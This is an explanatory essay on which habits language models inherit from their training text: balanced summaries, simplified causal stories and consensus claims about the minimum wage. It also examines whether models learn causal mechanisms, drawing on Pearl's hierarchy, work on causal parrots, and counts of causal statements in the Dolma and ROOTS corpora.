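# What language models inherit from their training text: explanations, consensus and narrative, and whether they learn the causes described

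## Training text, inherited patterns and causal mechanisms

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train such models on very large collections of web pages, books, news, encyclopaedias and scientific papers. Little of this text is raw observation. Writers have usually explained the facts, shortened them for readers, fitted them into a story or reported that experts agree on them. Researchers therefore ask which of these habits the models pick up. They also ask whether a model that fluently explains why one thing causes another has learned how the process works, or only how people write about it.

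### From corpus to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a body of text called the training corpus. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next piece. Training reduces the average penalty over the whole corpus.

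Suppose 100 passages in a corpus open with "A higher minimum wage reduces", 70 continue with "employment" and 30 with "poverty", and nothing earlier in the passages helps predict which word comes next. The average penalty is then lowest when the model gives "employment" a probability of 0.7 and "poverty" 0.3, whether or not a higher minimum wage actually reduces employment.

A real model generalises across wordings instead of keeping such a tally of phrases, so it can reproduce patterns of tone or explanation without copying any sentence. Generalising can also lead to something better than imitation. When a corpus is full of worked economics exercises, each with different figures, a model that can do the exercises predicts the text more accurately. The training objective alone does not determine whether a model learns to solve such problems or only to imitate the text.

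A model at this stage is a base model. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if it were continuing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on instructions paired with good answers, on human judgements of which answer is better, or on rewards for results that a program can check. Most people use only the resulting instruction-tuned model. Post-training makes some habits from the corpus more likely and others less likely, and it can add new ones. If raters prefer even-handed answers, the model will become more even-handed whatever the corpus was like. To find out whether a habit came from the corpus or from post-training, researchers have to search the corpus or compare the base model with its instruction-tuned version.

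### One question, four answers

An inherited pattern is a regularity of wording, explanation or emphasis in a model's output that comes from its training text. It can be a rhetorical habit, a simplified causal story or a consensus claim, meaning a statement presented as what experts or institutions agree on, with or without the evidence. All three appear in answers to the question of whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Economists have argued over this question for more than a century in textbooks, journals and newspapers, so there are many such patterns for a model to inherit.

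Asked about the minimum wage, a language model might write, "This is a complex issue on which economists disagree. On the one hand, supporters point to the benefits for people on low incomes; on the other, critics warn of unintended consequences. Much depends on the details." It could give the same answer about rent control. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, assembled the published studies of American minimum wages since 1992 and describe "on the one hand/on the other hand" summaries as the most common kind in academic papers. They also collected the estimates of employment effects that best captured each study's conclusions, mostly as chosen by the study's own authors. Of these, 79.3% were negative, and 47.9% were negative and statistically significant at the 5% level. Neumark and Shirley did not judge which studies were sound, so the count does not settle whether minimum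 wages reduce employment. But it suggests that a paper can give a balanced summary without much weighing of the evidence, and a model can learn the form of such summaries without learning to weigh evidence.

An answer that repeats the textbook story has more in it. Labour is like anything else that firms buy: when its price rises they buy less, so a minimum wage above the market level costs jobs. Behind this stands a proper model. Dube and Lindner (2024), in *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century*, give its standard form, in which the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in wages is

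−(1 − *s*)*σ* − *sη*

where *s* is labour's share in production, *σ* measures how readily firms replace workers with machinery, and *η* how strongly customers cut back when prices rise. With *s* = 0.3, *σ* = 0.5 and *η* = 1 (figures chosen only for illustration), a 10% rise in wages removes 6.5% of the jobs. Other values change the size of the loss but never turn it into a gain. The model assumes many firms that accept the going wage, free entry and exit of firms, and workplaces that workers regard as all alike. A simplified causal story is what remains when the conclusion travels without those assumptions.

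The argument that a minimum wage reduces employment often comes with a claim that economists agree. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *What Do Economists Think about the Minimum Wage?* quotes a 2002 textbook by Steven Landsburg, who writes that a person who produces $3.00 of output an hour finds no work at a minimum of $5.15, and that the evidence "has convinced most economists". An answer that follows this pattern repeats the claim of agreement, but writers make such claims in both directions. The Hoover Institution (2026) writes that most credible evidence shows job losses among low-skill workers. Scores of economists wrote in a 2019 letter, which Neumark and Shirley reproduce, that the weight of the evidence shows "little or no negative effects".

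Polls of economists give more mixed results. In 2015 the Kent A. Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its expert panel whether gradually raising the federal minimum wage to $15 would leave the employment rate of low-wage workers "substantially lower". With answers weighted by each expert's confidence, 34% agreed or strongly agreed, 37% were uncertain and 29% disagreed. The answer depends a good deal on what "substantially" means. In another of the center's polls on a $15 minimum, Abhijit Banerjee objected that the question was incomplete, asking whether a doubling of wages with a 1% fall in employment would count as a yes or a no. The phrase "economists agree" has no set threshold, but Geide-Stevenson and La Parra-Perez, in *Consensus Among Economists 2020*, reserve the term "strong consensus" for propositions that pass three tests, one of which is that at least two-thirds of respondents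 fall on the same side.

The most informative answer gives the conditions that determine whether employment falls or rises. One is the employer's power over wages, which economists call monopsony when it is strong. In a hypothetical town with a single employer, one resident will work for $9 an hour, a second only for $10, and each further worker wants a dollar more, but everyone gets the same wage. The first worker brings in $25 an hour, and each further worker brings in a dollar less than the one before. The employer stops at six workers and pays each $14 an hour. A seventh would bring in $19 an hour, but paying all seven $15 would add $21 to the hourly wage bill.

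Now suppose a law sets a minimum wage of $16. The employer must pay everyone at least that much, so hiring another worker at $16 no longer raises everyone else's pay. The employer therefore hires all eight people willing to work for $16, up from six. At a minimum of $22, only four workers bring in enough to cover their pay, so two of the original six lose their jobs. If many firms had competed for the same workers, the wage would have settled at $17 and nine people would have had jobs without a minimum wage law.

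| Legal minimum | Jobs with one employer | Jobs with many competing employers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 (wage $14) | 9 (wage $17) |
| $16 | 8 | 9 |
| $18 | 8 | 8 |
| $20 | 6 | 6 |
| $22 | 4 | 4 |

A minimum wage of $18 therefore creates two jobs in one town and destroys one in the other. The job gain can occur even if the employer has competitors. IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of minimum wages* attributes the same power over wages to frictions that tie workers to particular firms.

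There is evidence that the effect of minimum wages on employment changes sign with employer concentration. Azar, Huet-Vaughn and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labor Market Concentration*, compared local labour markets across the United States and found that employment rose after minimum-wage increases in the most concentrated markets and fell significantly where concentration was low. Popp (2023), in *Minimum Wages in Concentrated Labor Markets*, also reports a positive effect in highly concentrated German markets. However, concentration is a rough measure of employers' power over wages, because workers may be unable to change jobs easily even where there are many employers.

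The average effect of minimum wages on employment is also disputed. Economists often express it as an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in the affected workers' wages. The review *Own-Wage Elasticity* puts the median of 72 published studies at −0.13, which means that job losses offset about 13% of the potential gain in earnings. In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) reanalyzed two influential findings of little or no job loss and generally found significant losses. They attribute the earlier results to choices of variables, events, samples and weights. Estimates for a single policy can differ even in sign. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) reports elasticities from −0.29 to +0.26 across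 32 specifications. A good answer to whether minimum wages reduce employment therefore includes the conditions it depends on and the doubt that remains once they are stated.

### Inherited patterns and factual errors

A pattern that a model inherits from its training text can be accurate, and a false answer may have causes unrelated to that text.

When a true sentence loses a condition, the error can be hard to detect. The 2019 letter limited its claim to "previous, modest increases". Neumark and Shirley dispute even this limited claim. If it is true, though, removing those three words turns it into a forecast for every increase, including the $22 minimum, and a reader who checks it against studies of past increases will find nothing wrong. Overstated certainty is missed in much the same way, as when "most studies suggest" becomes "studies show".

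Other sentences are false but common. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training text. In one example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answers that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis, a claim many people have made in writing.

The same model answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. This is a different kind of error, because the model had failed to learn multiplication and was not repeating a wrong figure that some body of writing promotes. If a model invented an elasticity and attributed it to an economist who never published it, that would be the same kind of error as the multiplication, even if the style was familiar. Fitting the corpus more closely should reduce multiplication errors, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce myths about knuckles, and it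 may well produce more of them.

Some claims in training text were true when written but are no longer true. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *A new consensus on the minimum wage?* (2021) quotes an American editorial of January 1987 that announced "a virtual consensus among economists" against the minimum wage. This was a fair report of the profession's views at the time. Dube and Lindner describe a consensus on the policy's harmful effects that formed after the 1960s and broke up in the early 1990s, when researchers began to compare states that had raised their minimum with states that had not. Later work overturned the claim of consensus, but whether minimum wages reduce employment is still an open question. The editorial remains in the archive, and a model that repeats its sentence in the present tense makes an error, even though the sentence was accurate in 1987.

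An accuracy score will detect the arithmetic error and probably the one about knuckles. It can miss the omitted condition entirely, and it will detect the outdated consensus only if the answer key is up to date.

### Describing a cause and knowing its mechanism

A causal mechanism is the process by which a change in one thing changes another, and it fixes what would happen if somebody stepped in. Researchers write mechanisms down as a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable arises from its causes and from chance. The one-employer town nearly has one already. Let *m* be a legal minimum above the wage that the employer would choose, and let *u* stand for luck, say a good tourist season that adds *u* dollars to what each worker brings in. Then

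jobs = the smaller of (*m* − 8) and (26 + *u* − *m*)

The left expression is the number of people willing to work at that wage, and the right expression is the number of workers whose output is worth at least that wage. Setting *u* to zero gives the one-employer column of the table, except for the row without a minimum.

Researchers can seldom infer such equations directly from data because of confounders, which are common causes that make two things vary together though neither causes the other. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 0.79 correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel laureates per head. Equations in which chocolate produces laureates fit these data reasonably well, and so do equations in which national wealth produces both, but only the second set is believable. The paper's title refers to models that recite causal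 facts from text without having the causal model behind them. Confounding also affects minimum-wage research. Seattle raised its minimum wage during an exceptional boom, and the boom may have hidden or offset any job losses.

Causal questions come at three levels, a scheme that Zečević and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

- **Observation** asks what seeing one thing tells us about another. People in the street are carrying umbrellas, so is it likely to rain? For the minimum wage: do states with a higher minimum have fewer teenagers in work?
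- **Intervention** means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. If a shop hands an umbrella to every passer-by, does rain become more likely? For the minimum wage: what happens to teenage employment if this state raises its minimum to $15?
- **Counterfactual** questions concern a particular case that has already happened. You got wet yesterday; would you have stayed dry with an umbrella? For the minimum wage: would the waiter who lost his job in March still have it if the January increase had not gone through?

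Training text contains ready-made answers at every level. A model can repeat an experimental result that it could not have predicted. It can also repeat the conditional answer. *Do minimum wage hikes result in job losses?* (Azar, 2025), which is written for general readers, gives "It depends on the labor market" in its subtitle. Even a good explanation of monopsony may therefore be repeated from the training text.

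A model that learned the mechanism and a model that learned only the description might explain the one-employer town equally well. Their answers should differ when the minimum wage goes from $18 to $22, or when a dozen rival firms open in the town while the minimum stays at $18. In both cases, a model with the mechanism would change its answer from a gain in jobs to a loss. It would keep its answer if somebody replaced the words for the workers and the wage with made-up ones and left the numbers alone. A model with only the description should do well on cases that resemble the ones people have written about, and elsewhere tend to predict the usual sign of the effect. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on changes of setting of this kind, with the minimum wage as its opening illustration. No single test can be conclusive, because enough varied descriptions will cover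 many of the altered cases too.

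## Theoretical arguments on learning causes from text

In pretraining, a language model only receives text that people have already written. It does not run experiments, such as raising a minimum wage to see what happens, so some researchers conclude that it cannot learn causes. They rely mainly on a theorem about what any learner can infer from observation alone.

### What observation leaves open

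In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns Judea Pearl's three levels of observation, intervention and counterfactual. The level of intervention "collapses" into the level of observation if every structural causal model that gives the same observational probabilities as the one that actually produced the data also agrees with it on the result of every intervention. An onlooker could then work out the effects of actions just by watching. According to the theorem, this almost never happens, and the counterfactual level almost never collapses into the level of intervention either. "Almost never" means that the exceptions have measure zero, just as a dart has zero probability of landing on one exact point of the board. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the theorem formally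 and concludes that nobody can infer causes without additional assumptions.

Two small models show why. Let *X* be a country's chocolate consumption and *Y* its Nobel laureates per head, each measured from its average in some convenient unit. In the first model, which uses equations from Zečević and colleagues, national wealth *E*₃ raises both:

*X* = *E*₃ + *E*₁

*Y* = 2*E*₃ + *E*₂

The terms *E*₁ and *E*₂ stand for everything else that matters. All three are independent and have variance 1. In the second model chocolate itself produces laureates. Here *X* has variance 2, and

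*Y* = *X* + *E*

where *E* is independent of *X* and has variance 3.

| | Wealth causes both | Chocolate causes laureates |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of *X* | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Variance of *Y* | 4 × 1 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Covariance of *X* and *Y* | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Change in *Y* if a law raises *X* by 1 | 0 | 1 |

If all the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, the variances and the covariance determine everything that could be learned from data on *X* and *Y*. In both models, a country that eats one more unit of chocolate has, on average, one more unit of laureates. A law that raises chocolate consumption by one unit replaces the equation for *X* and leaves the equation for *Y* unchanged. The number of laureates then stays the same in the first model, where the equation for *Y* does not contain *X*, but rises by one unit in the second, where it does.

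Both models give a correlation of 2/√10, or about 0.63, whereas the real one is 0.791. Giving wealth a variance of about 2.27 instead of 1 raises the first model's correlation to the real figure, and a second model with *Y* = 1.39*X* + *E* can again match the first exactly. Data on more countries would only make the estimate of 0.791 more precise. People reject the second model because of what they already know about chocolate and prizes.

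The example depends on its errors being normal. Ibeling and Icard point out in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) that observation alone can identify a linear model if its errors are not normal and there are no hidden common causes. But those assumptions have to come from outside the data. Without assuming linearity, some equation leading from chocolate to laureates, with a suitable error term, will fit any data on the two. Ibeling and Icard also prove that no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to yield counterfactuals from experiments in general, even if we know the order in which the variables arise.

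A treatment can even be associated with better outcomes when giving it to everyone would make outcomes worse. In an example by Bareinboim and colleagues, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who don't. But 25% of patients would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. Patients who take the drug survive more often because doctors give it to those who benefit from it.

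Experiments leave questions open too. Suppose half of all patients survive only with a certain drug and the other half only without it. In a trial, about half of each group would survive, which could also happen with a drug that does nothing. A patient who died untreated would have lived with the first drug but not with the second, so the trial cannot show whether treatment would have saved that patient.

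The theorem therefore rules out causal knowledge for a learner that has only observations of some variables and no justified assumptions about how they arise. More data of the same kind or a bigger model would not help. The theorem does not rule out causal knowledge for a learner that has the results of experiments, or for one whose inductive bias (its tendency to adopt some kinds of rule over others when limited data fit several) happens to suit the world. The theorem is hard to apply to language models because it is unclear what kind of observation a sentence is.

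### Sentences as observations

Zečević and colleagues use the example of air getting colder with altitude. A researcher who has altitude and temperature measurements from many towns needs assumptions, such as linear equations with non-normal errors, to conclude from them that altitude lowers temperature. An encyclopaedia article already states this conclusion, so anyone can repeat it without measuring anything. The Pile, a corpus used to train Meta's OPT model, contains more than 6 GiB of Wikipedia text.

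Scientific writing is full of such conclusions. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) gives the example of a textbook passage on a chain of coupled oscillators, which might report that intervening on the middle one decouples the two at the ends. For a model in pretraining, this sentence is observational data, but it describes the result of an intervention. A model that learns only correlations can therefore still answer causal questions correctly, because some of those correlations are between questions and statements of causal fact. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem.

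They also give it a formal definition. One structural causal model (SCM) is a "meta SCM" with respect to another if observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second. Their example models chocolate and laureates with tosses of fair coins. The first coin decides whether a country is rich. The country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and a second coin lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and a third coin lands heads. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do, because they are all rich.

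An order to eat more chocolate would leave the share at a quarter, but someone who only observes cannot know that. Suppose a text contains the causal diagram, with arrows from wealth to both chocolate and laureates, and none from chocolate to laureates. A reader who has the diagram and the overall share can work out the right answer without knowing how wealth produces either.

The paper's main conjecture is that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact appeared in its training text and was the answer that best reduced the training error. For example, the question of whether altitude affects temperature tends to appear alongside the statement that it does, because the same physical facts lie behind both. A causal parrot has learned this correlation but has no equation for temperature.

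It is less clear how much this counts against language models. The paper's abstract states that they "cannot be causal". Yet the paper defines a model as causal with respect to a question if it can give the right interventional answer, and Zečević and colleagues add that the source of the fact does not matter. A model that repeats a memorised answer therefore does as well on that question as a physicist, although only the physicist can work out the temperature at a height that nobody has written about. The case against language models therefore has to rest on generalisation, which Zečević and colleagues do not expect from them. The paper also lists the causal hierarchy theorem among its reasons, but because of the loophole, the theorem cannot settle the matter for text that reports interventions.

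People also write down equations, not just conclusions. As with economics exercises, a model predicts the worked examples in meteorology textbooks better if it can apply the formula for how temperature falls with height. A model that can do this is much closer to the mechanism than one that only repeats the conclusion, even though it learned the formula from text.

The paper's evidence for the conjecture is mixed. Proving it would require finding the relevant causal facts in the training data, showing that they minimise the training error, and showing that models give them as answers. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult, and tested only the last. One set of 20 questions asked about chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly and OPT 20%. These questions state all the necessary facts, so recalling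 the training text helps little, and the failures fit the conjecture. But GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly. It may have trained on the questions, which were online by then, though the researchers call this speculative.

Another result fits recitation better. When asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, GPT-3 chose the metal. When the prompt presented that answer as what most people say and continued with "but in reality", GPT-3 replied that they weigh the same. The new wording made the prompt look like the start of a passage that corrects a popular mistake, but it added no information about weights.

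*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that language models are trained to predict words in the order in which they appear, whereas a causal model builds effects from their causes, and the two orders often differ. When a text mentions two unrelated events, a language model may treat the one mentioned first as the cause of the other. This is a plausible source of error, but it does not show that language models cannot discover causality. One can factor a joint probability in any order without losing information, so predicting words from left to right does not by itself limit which relations a model can represent.

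### Performing well when the environment changes

The best argument on the other side is that a system must learn a causal model to keep making good decisions after its environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this for a large class of changes in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, so for those changes no other inductive bias is enough without a causal model.

The coin-toss countries can illustrate how the proof works. An agent bets on whether a country has many laureates or few, and earns a point if it is right. Before the bet, an experimenter announces that she will give the country many laureates with probability *p* and otherwise leave the number unchanged. The chance of "many" is then *p* + (1 − *p*)/4, so a good agent switches its bet from "few" to "many" when *p* passes 1/3.

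The experimenter now also orders the whole country to eat more chocolate. An agent with the correct causal model still switches to "many" at *p* = 1/3. An agent that mistakes the correlation for an effect believes the chance of "many" is already 1/2 when *p* is zero, so it bets on "many" for every *p* above zero. At *p* = 0.2 it is right 40% of the time, while the opposite bet would be right 60% of the time. An observer can use the switching point to calculate the effect of chocolate that the agent's policy implies.

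The general proof does the same with every variable that affects the reward. It considers "local" interventions, which fix, shift or flip a variable without regard to the others, and random mixtures of them. If an agent makes the best decision after all of these, then in almost all environments its decisions determine the whole causal graph behind the reward, together with the probabilities. If its decisions fall slightly short of the best, a shortfall called regret, they determine an approximate causal model. For small regret, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can find good decisions. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 small simulated environments, reconstructing the causal graphs from agents' decisions and measuring how the errors changed with regret.

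The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves and that the agent's decision does not change the environment. Pure prediction meets the second condition, so the theorem can in principle apply to a program that predicts text. Richens and Everitt expect but do not prove a similar result for agents that do change their environment. Judging by their titles, two later papers extend the theorem: *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites.

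Robustness is the harder condition for a language model to meet. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting the next word accurately. The causes of that word include the writer, what the writer has read and, further back, the mountains or labour markets that the writer describes. A model that still predicted well after interventions on any of these would have a causal model of them all. But pretraining only measures accuracy on text from the one world that people have written about, and the theorem does not show that such training produces robustness. Richens and Everitt state explicitly that an incentive to learn a causal model is not enough, because no training method can produce a robust agent if the training data fit more than one causal structure, as data on chocolate and laureates do. Reports of experiments can give language models the missing causal information, but only where somebody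 has done the experiment or understood the mechanism.

The phrase "learned a causal model" is also easy to overinterpret, because the proof shows only that an outsider could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. An agent that had memorized the right decision for every possible change would also pass, so the theorem does not distinguish understanding from complete memorization. Incomplete memorization can be detected, however, because if no approximately correct causal model can be reconstructed from an agent's decisions, there must be some intervention after which the agent does badly, and researchers can look for it.

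Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, proposes how training on text could produce causal knowledge. A corpus contains the same words in a great many contexts. Some changes of context alter the next word and others don't, and training adjusts the model to reflect this. In Pietsch's view, this follows the logic of the experimental method, in which a scientist varies one circumstance at a time and watches the result.

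The comparison is useful but incomplete. An experimenter holds the other circumstances constant, while two passages in a corpus usually differ in many ways at once, for reasons that depend on their writers. Training directly captures which words make a difference to other words. Pietsch accepts that these relationships match the world only if the training corpora are "adequately chosen". That condition is probably met for altitude and temperature, which many people have measured, but it is much less certain for a claim that writers repeat mainly because others have made it.

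These arguments about pretraining don't cover all of an assistant's training. When developers reward a model for results that a program can check, the model's output becomes a kind of intervention, and its consequence feeds back into training. Even passive training might teach a model a strategy for experimenting, and researchers have tested this possibility with models they trained themselves.

### The value of recalled knowledge

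In their 2023 paper *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Emre Kıcıman and co-authors take the more practical view that recalled causal knowledge is useful in itself. They tested models on the Tübingen pairs, 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature, where the task is to decide which variable causes the other. The models saw only the names of the variables, not the measurements, and did very well. Zečević and colleagues report that Kıcıman and co-authors accept the recitation of causal facts as a reasonable explanation for this result.

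The causal hierarchy theorem lends this view some support. It implies that nobody can draw causal conclusions from observations without causal assumptions, and researchers usually take those assumptions from experts and the literature. A language model that recalls that wealth affects both chocolate consumption and science gives an analyst the assumption needed to choose between the two chocolate models. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* similarly argues that the model has only absorbed regularities in how scientists write about causes, but that these regularities follow real causal structure because the scientists understand it.

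Zečević and colleagues object that the answer key for the Tübingen pairs is not guaranteed to be correct, and that some pairs are odd, such as one linking the week of measurement to the protein content of cows' milk. Yet they too recommend language models as a head start for causal research. The two sides disagree mostly about the word "causal" and largely agree that an analyst should check a recalled diagram.

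In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others have found out. A buyer does not need to know how a product is made, because the price summarises much of the detail about its production. Similarly, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. People can also act on a changing world, build new models of it and revise them when the evidence changes. Farrell and colleagues argue that cultural technologies depend on these abilities and do not replace them. On this view, a language model passes on causal knowledge roughly as a library does, although it can also rearrange what it holds.

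A cultural technology may do more than repeat its training text. Farrell and colleagues themselves write that large models might find patterns in human knowledge that no individual can see. If one author reports that A causes B and another that B causes C, a model that combines the two reports can produce the claim that A causes C, even if that claim appears nowhere in its corpus.

Proponents of the view have continued to hold it as the models have improved. In an August 2025 follow-up, quoted in the blog post *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell granted that the models had improved on various metrics but still defended the comparison. *AI as Social Technology*, by two of the four authors, calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Better test scores cannot easily refute a proposal about how to classify something, but Farrell and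 colleagues also make a claim about accuracy, which can be tested.

### What recitation predicts

A test of whether language models learn causes has to cover more than the causes a passage names. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, separates "semantic causality", the causal relations a text expresses or implies, from questions about what would happen if someone intervened. A model can appear to succeed at both by reciting its training text, but researchers can test three predictions of the view that models are reciting.

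Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate in the situations that are most common in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely new ones. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's accuracy on causal relations with how often its training corpus mentions them. However, a model that learns mechanisms would also benefit from reading more about them, so a link between frequency and accuracy is weak evidence that a model has not learned them. The evidence would be stronger if frequency still affected accuracy when the question contained all the information needed to answer it.

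The recitation view also predicts that models will fail when the setting reverses the usual effect. On a clear, still winter night, cold air can collect in a valley, and the temperature then rises with altitude for some way up the slope. A model that only recites that higher places are colder should give the usual answer even if the question describes such a night. Meteorologists have written a great deal about these inversions, so good tests need less familiar reversals.

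Finally, a model that depends on remembered sentences should be less accurate when a question replaces familiar words with invented ones. If altitude and temperature become "blen" and "torv", no remembered sentence about mountains applies. The question must then state that blen lowers torv, because nobody could otherwise know it. Even with that information, the model should do little better than guess.

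## Counts of causal claims and stories in training corpora

Researchers have to search a model's training text to find out whether the model is most accurate about the causes that the text mentions most often, but most developers keep their corpora private. Two exceptions are Dolma and ROOTS. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo on Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model predicts), and the BigScience research collaboration trained BLOOM on ROOTS, which contains 1.6 terabytes of text in many languages.

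### Causal claims in two open corpora

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) searched both corpora for causal statements and compared the counts with the two models' answers. Their paper, *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, was later retitled *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*. They took 1,900 relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and 814 from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims extracted from the web. The other relations came from six causal diagrams on medicine, Arctic sea ice and car insurance.

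In their main search, Feng and colleagues looked for near-exact matches to 21 phrasings, such as "X causes Y" and "Y is a result of X". In Dolma, they found 13,652 statements that smoking causes lung cancer and 99 that lung cancer causes smoking. Across all the relations and both corpora, they found that correct statements outnumbered incorrect ones twelvefold on average.

| Relations | Dolma, correct | Dolma, incorrect | ROOTS, correct | ROOTS, incorrect |
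|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 28,812 | 1,127 | 814 | 118 |
| ConceptNet | 41,407 | 3,410 | 1,176 | 131 |
| CauseNet | 949,427 | 107,070 | 24,591 | 4,236 |

The ratio of correct to reversed statements runs from about 6 to about 26, and it depends heavily on the search method. A looser search accepted any passage in which the cause, a causal verb and the effect appeared in that order within a short stretch of text. For ConceptNet, it found 6.4 million correct statements in Dolma and 5.1 million reversed ones, but many of the reversed hits were spurious. One passage, for example, listed the main types of lung cancer and then named smoking among the causes. Searching by meaning did not help either, because the software gave "smoking causes lung cancer" and "lung cancer causes smoking" a similarity of 0.99 out of 1.

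Even the strict search has problems. String matching does not distinguish claims from denials, so a statistics lesson that quotes "lung cancer causes smoking" as a mistake would be counted as claiming it. One of the 21 phrasings, "[cause] is impacted by [effect]", reverses cause and effect. The reverse of a true relation can also be true, since poverty and illness can each cause the other. Feng and colleagues kept only CauseNet relations with at least 100 web sources, so these were bound to be common in a web corpus.

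Still, a gap of 13,652 to 99 is too large for such errors to explain. For well-known causes, a model that only repeated the majority of its text would usually get the direction right. The counts don't show this for a disputed question like the minimum wage, because there is no agreed answer to sort the statements by.

### Frequency and accuracy

Feng and colleagues then asked the models, for each pair, whether X causes Y and whether Y causes X. They grouped the relations by number of mentions, averaged accuracy within each group, and correlated accuracy with mentions across the groups. The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The Spearman coefficient measures how consistently accuracy rises with mentions, even if the points don't follow a straight line. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

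| Model and relations | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, causal graphs | 0.85* | 0.60 |
| OLMo, ConceptNet | 0.50 | 0.87* |
| OLMo, CauseNet | 0.38 | 0.95* |
| BLOOM, causal graphs | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| BLOOM, ConceptNet | 0.61 | 0.90* |
| BLOOM, CauseNet | 0.01 | 0.69* |

The paper calls these correlations strong. The rank correlations mostly are, but the Pearson coefficient for BLOOM on CauseNet is practically zero. A low Pearson value doesn't necessarily count against the hypothesis, because a model presumably learns less from the thousandth mention of a cause than from the tenth, which would make the relationship a curve rather than a straight line.

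Grouping the questions is a bigger problem, because correlations across groups greatly exaggerate how well frequency predicts any single answer. Suppose a model answers 55% of questions correctly in the group with the fewest mentions and 57.5%, 60%, 62.5% and 65% in the next four. Accuracy and frequency rank correlate perfectly across the five groups, at 1.0, but the correlation across individual questions is only about 0.07, because whether an answer is right depends mostly on things other than frequency. Correlations across groups can still show that frequency matters on average.

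OLMo and BLOOM also did little better than guessing, so there was little accuracy to explain. Half of the ConceptNet and CauseNet questions are reversed, so guessing gives 50%. OLMo averaged about 60% over prompts with zero to four worked examples. BLOOM, with three examples, scored 50% on ConceptNet and 51% on CauseNet. Its precision and recall on ConceptNet imply that it answered yes to about 72% of the true relations and about the same share of the reversed ones. GPT-4o did much better, with 82% and 90%, but nobody outside OpenAI can search its corpus.

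Reversed statements seem to have a separate effect. Feng and colleagues measured a model's confidence in a true relation as the share of yes answers it gave when asked repeatedly. They compared this with the ratio of reversed mentions to correct ones, which for smoking is 99/13,652, or about 0.007. Confidence fell as the ratio rose, with Pearson coefficients between −0.66 and −0.98 in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, BLOOM on CauseNet, neither coefficient was significant. Some of this decline may be reasonable, because people write about both directions more often when a relation runs both ways.

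### Causes with invented names

Counts cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effects of other features of well-known causal relations. The link between smoking and lung cancer, for example, is common in text, but it is also strong, undisputed and easy to name. To isolate the effect of repetition, Feng and colleagues made up 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted sentences stating these relations into 100,000 documents from Dolma, with 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 mentions of each relation, and trained OLMo further on the modified documents.

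Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of mentions, with a Pearson coefficient of 0.97. With only four levels, this order would come up by chance one time in 24. In two further experiments, every correct relation appeared 1,000 times, and the researchers added between 0 and 1,000 sentences that reversed it in one experiment and denied it in the other. Confidence in the correct relation fell as the number of added sentences rose, with Pearson coefficients of −0.91 for reversals and −0.89 for denials.

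This experiment is better evidence than the counts because the researchers set the frequencies themselves. Repetition alone made the model more accurate, and contradiction alone made it less confident. But the researchers added the sentences after pretraining, using a method that trains a comparatively small set of extra parameters, and pretraining may work differently. Because the words were nonsense, the model also had no information about them except the inserted sentences. A person who had read about blaonge only in such sentences would depend on repetition too. The experiment therefore shows how a model recalls claims when it has no other way to answer, but not how much it relies on recall when it knows something else about the subject.

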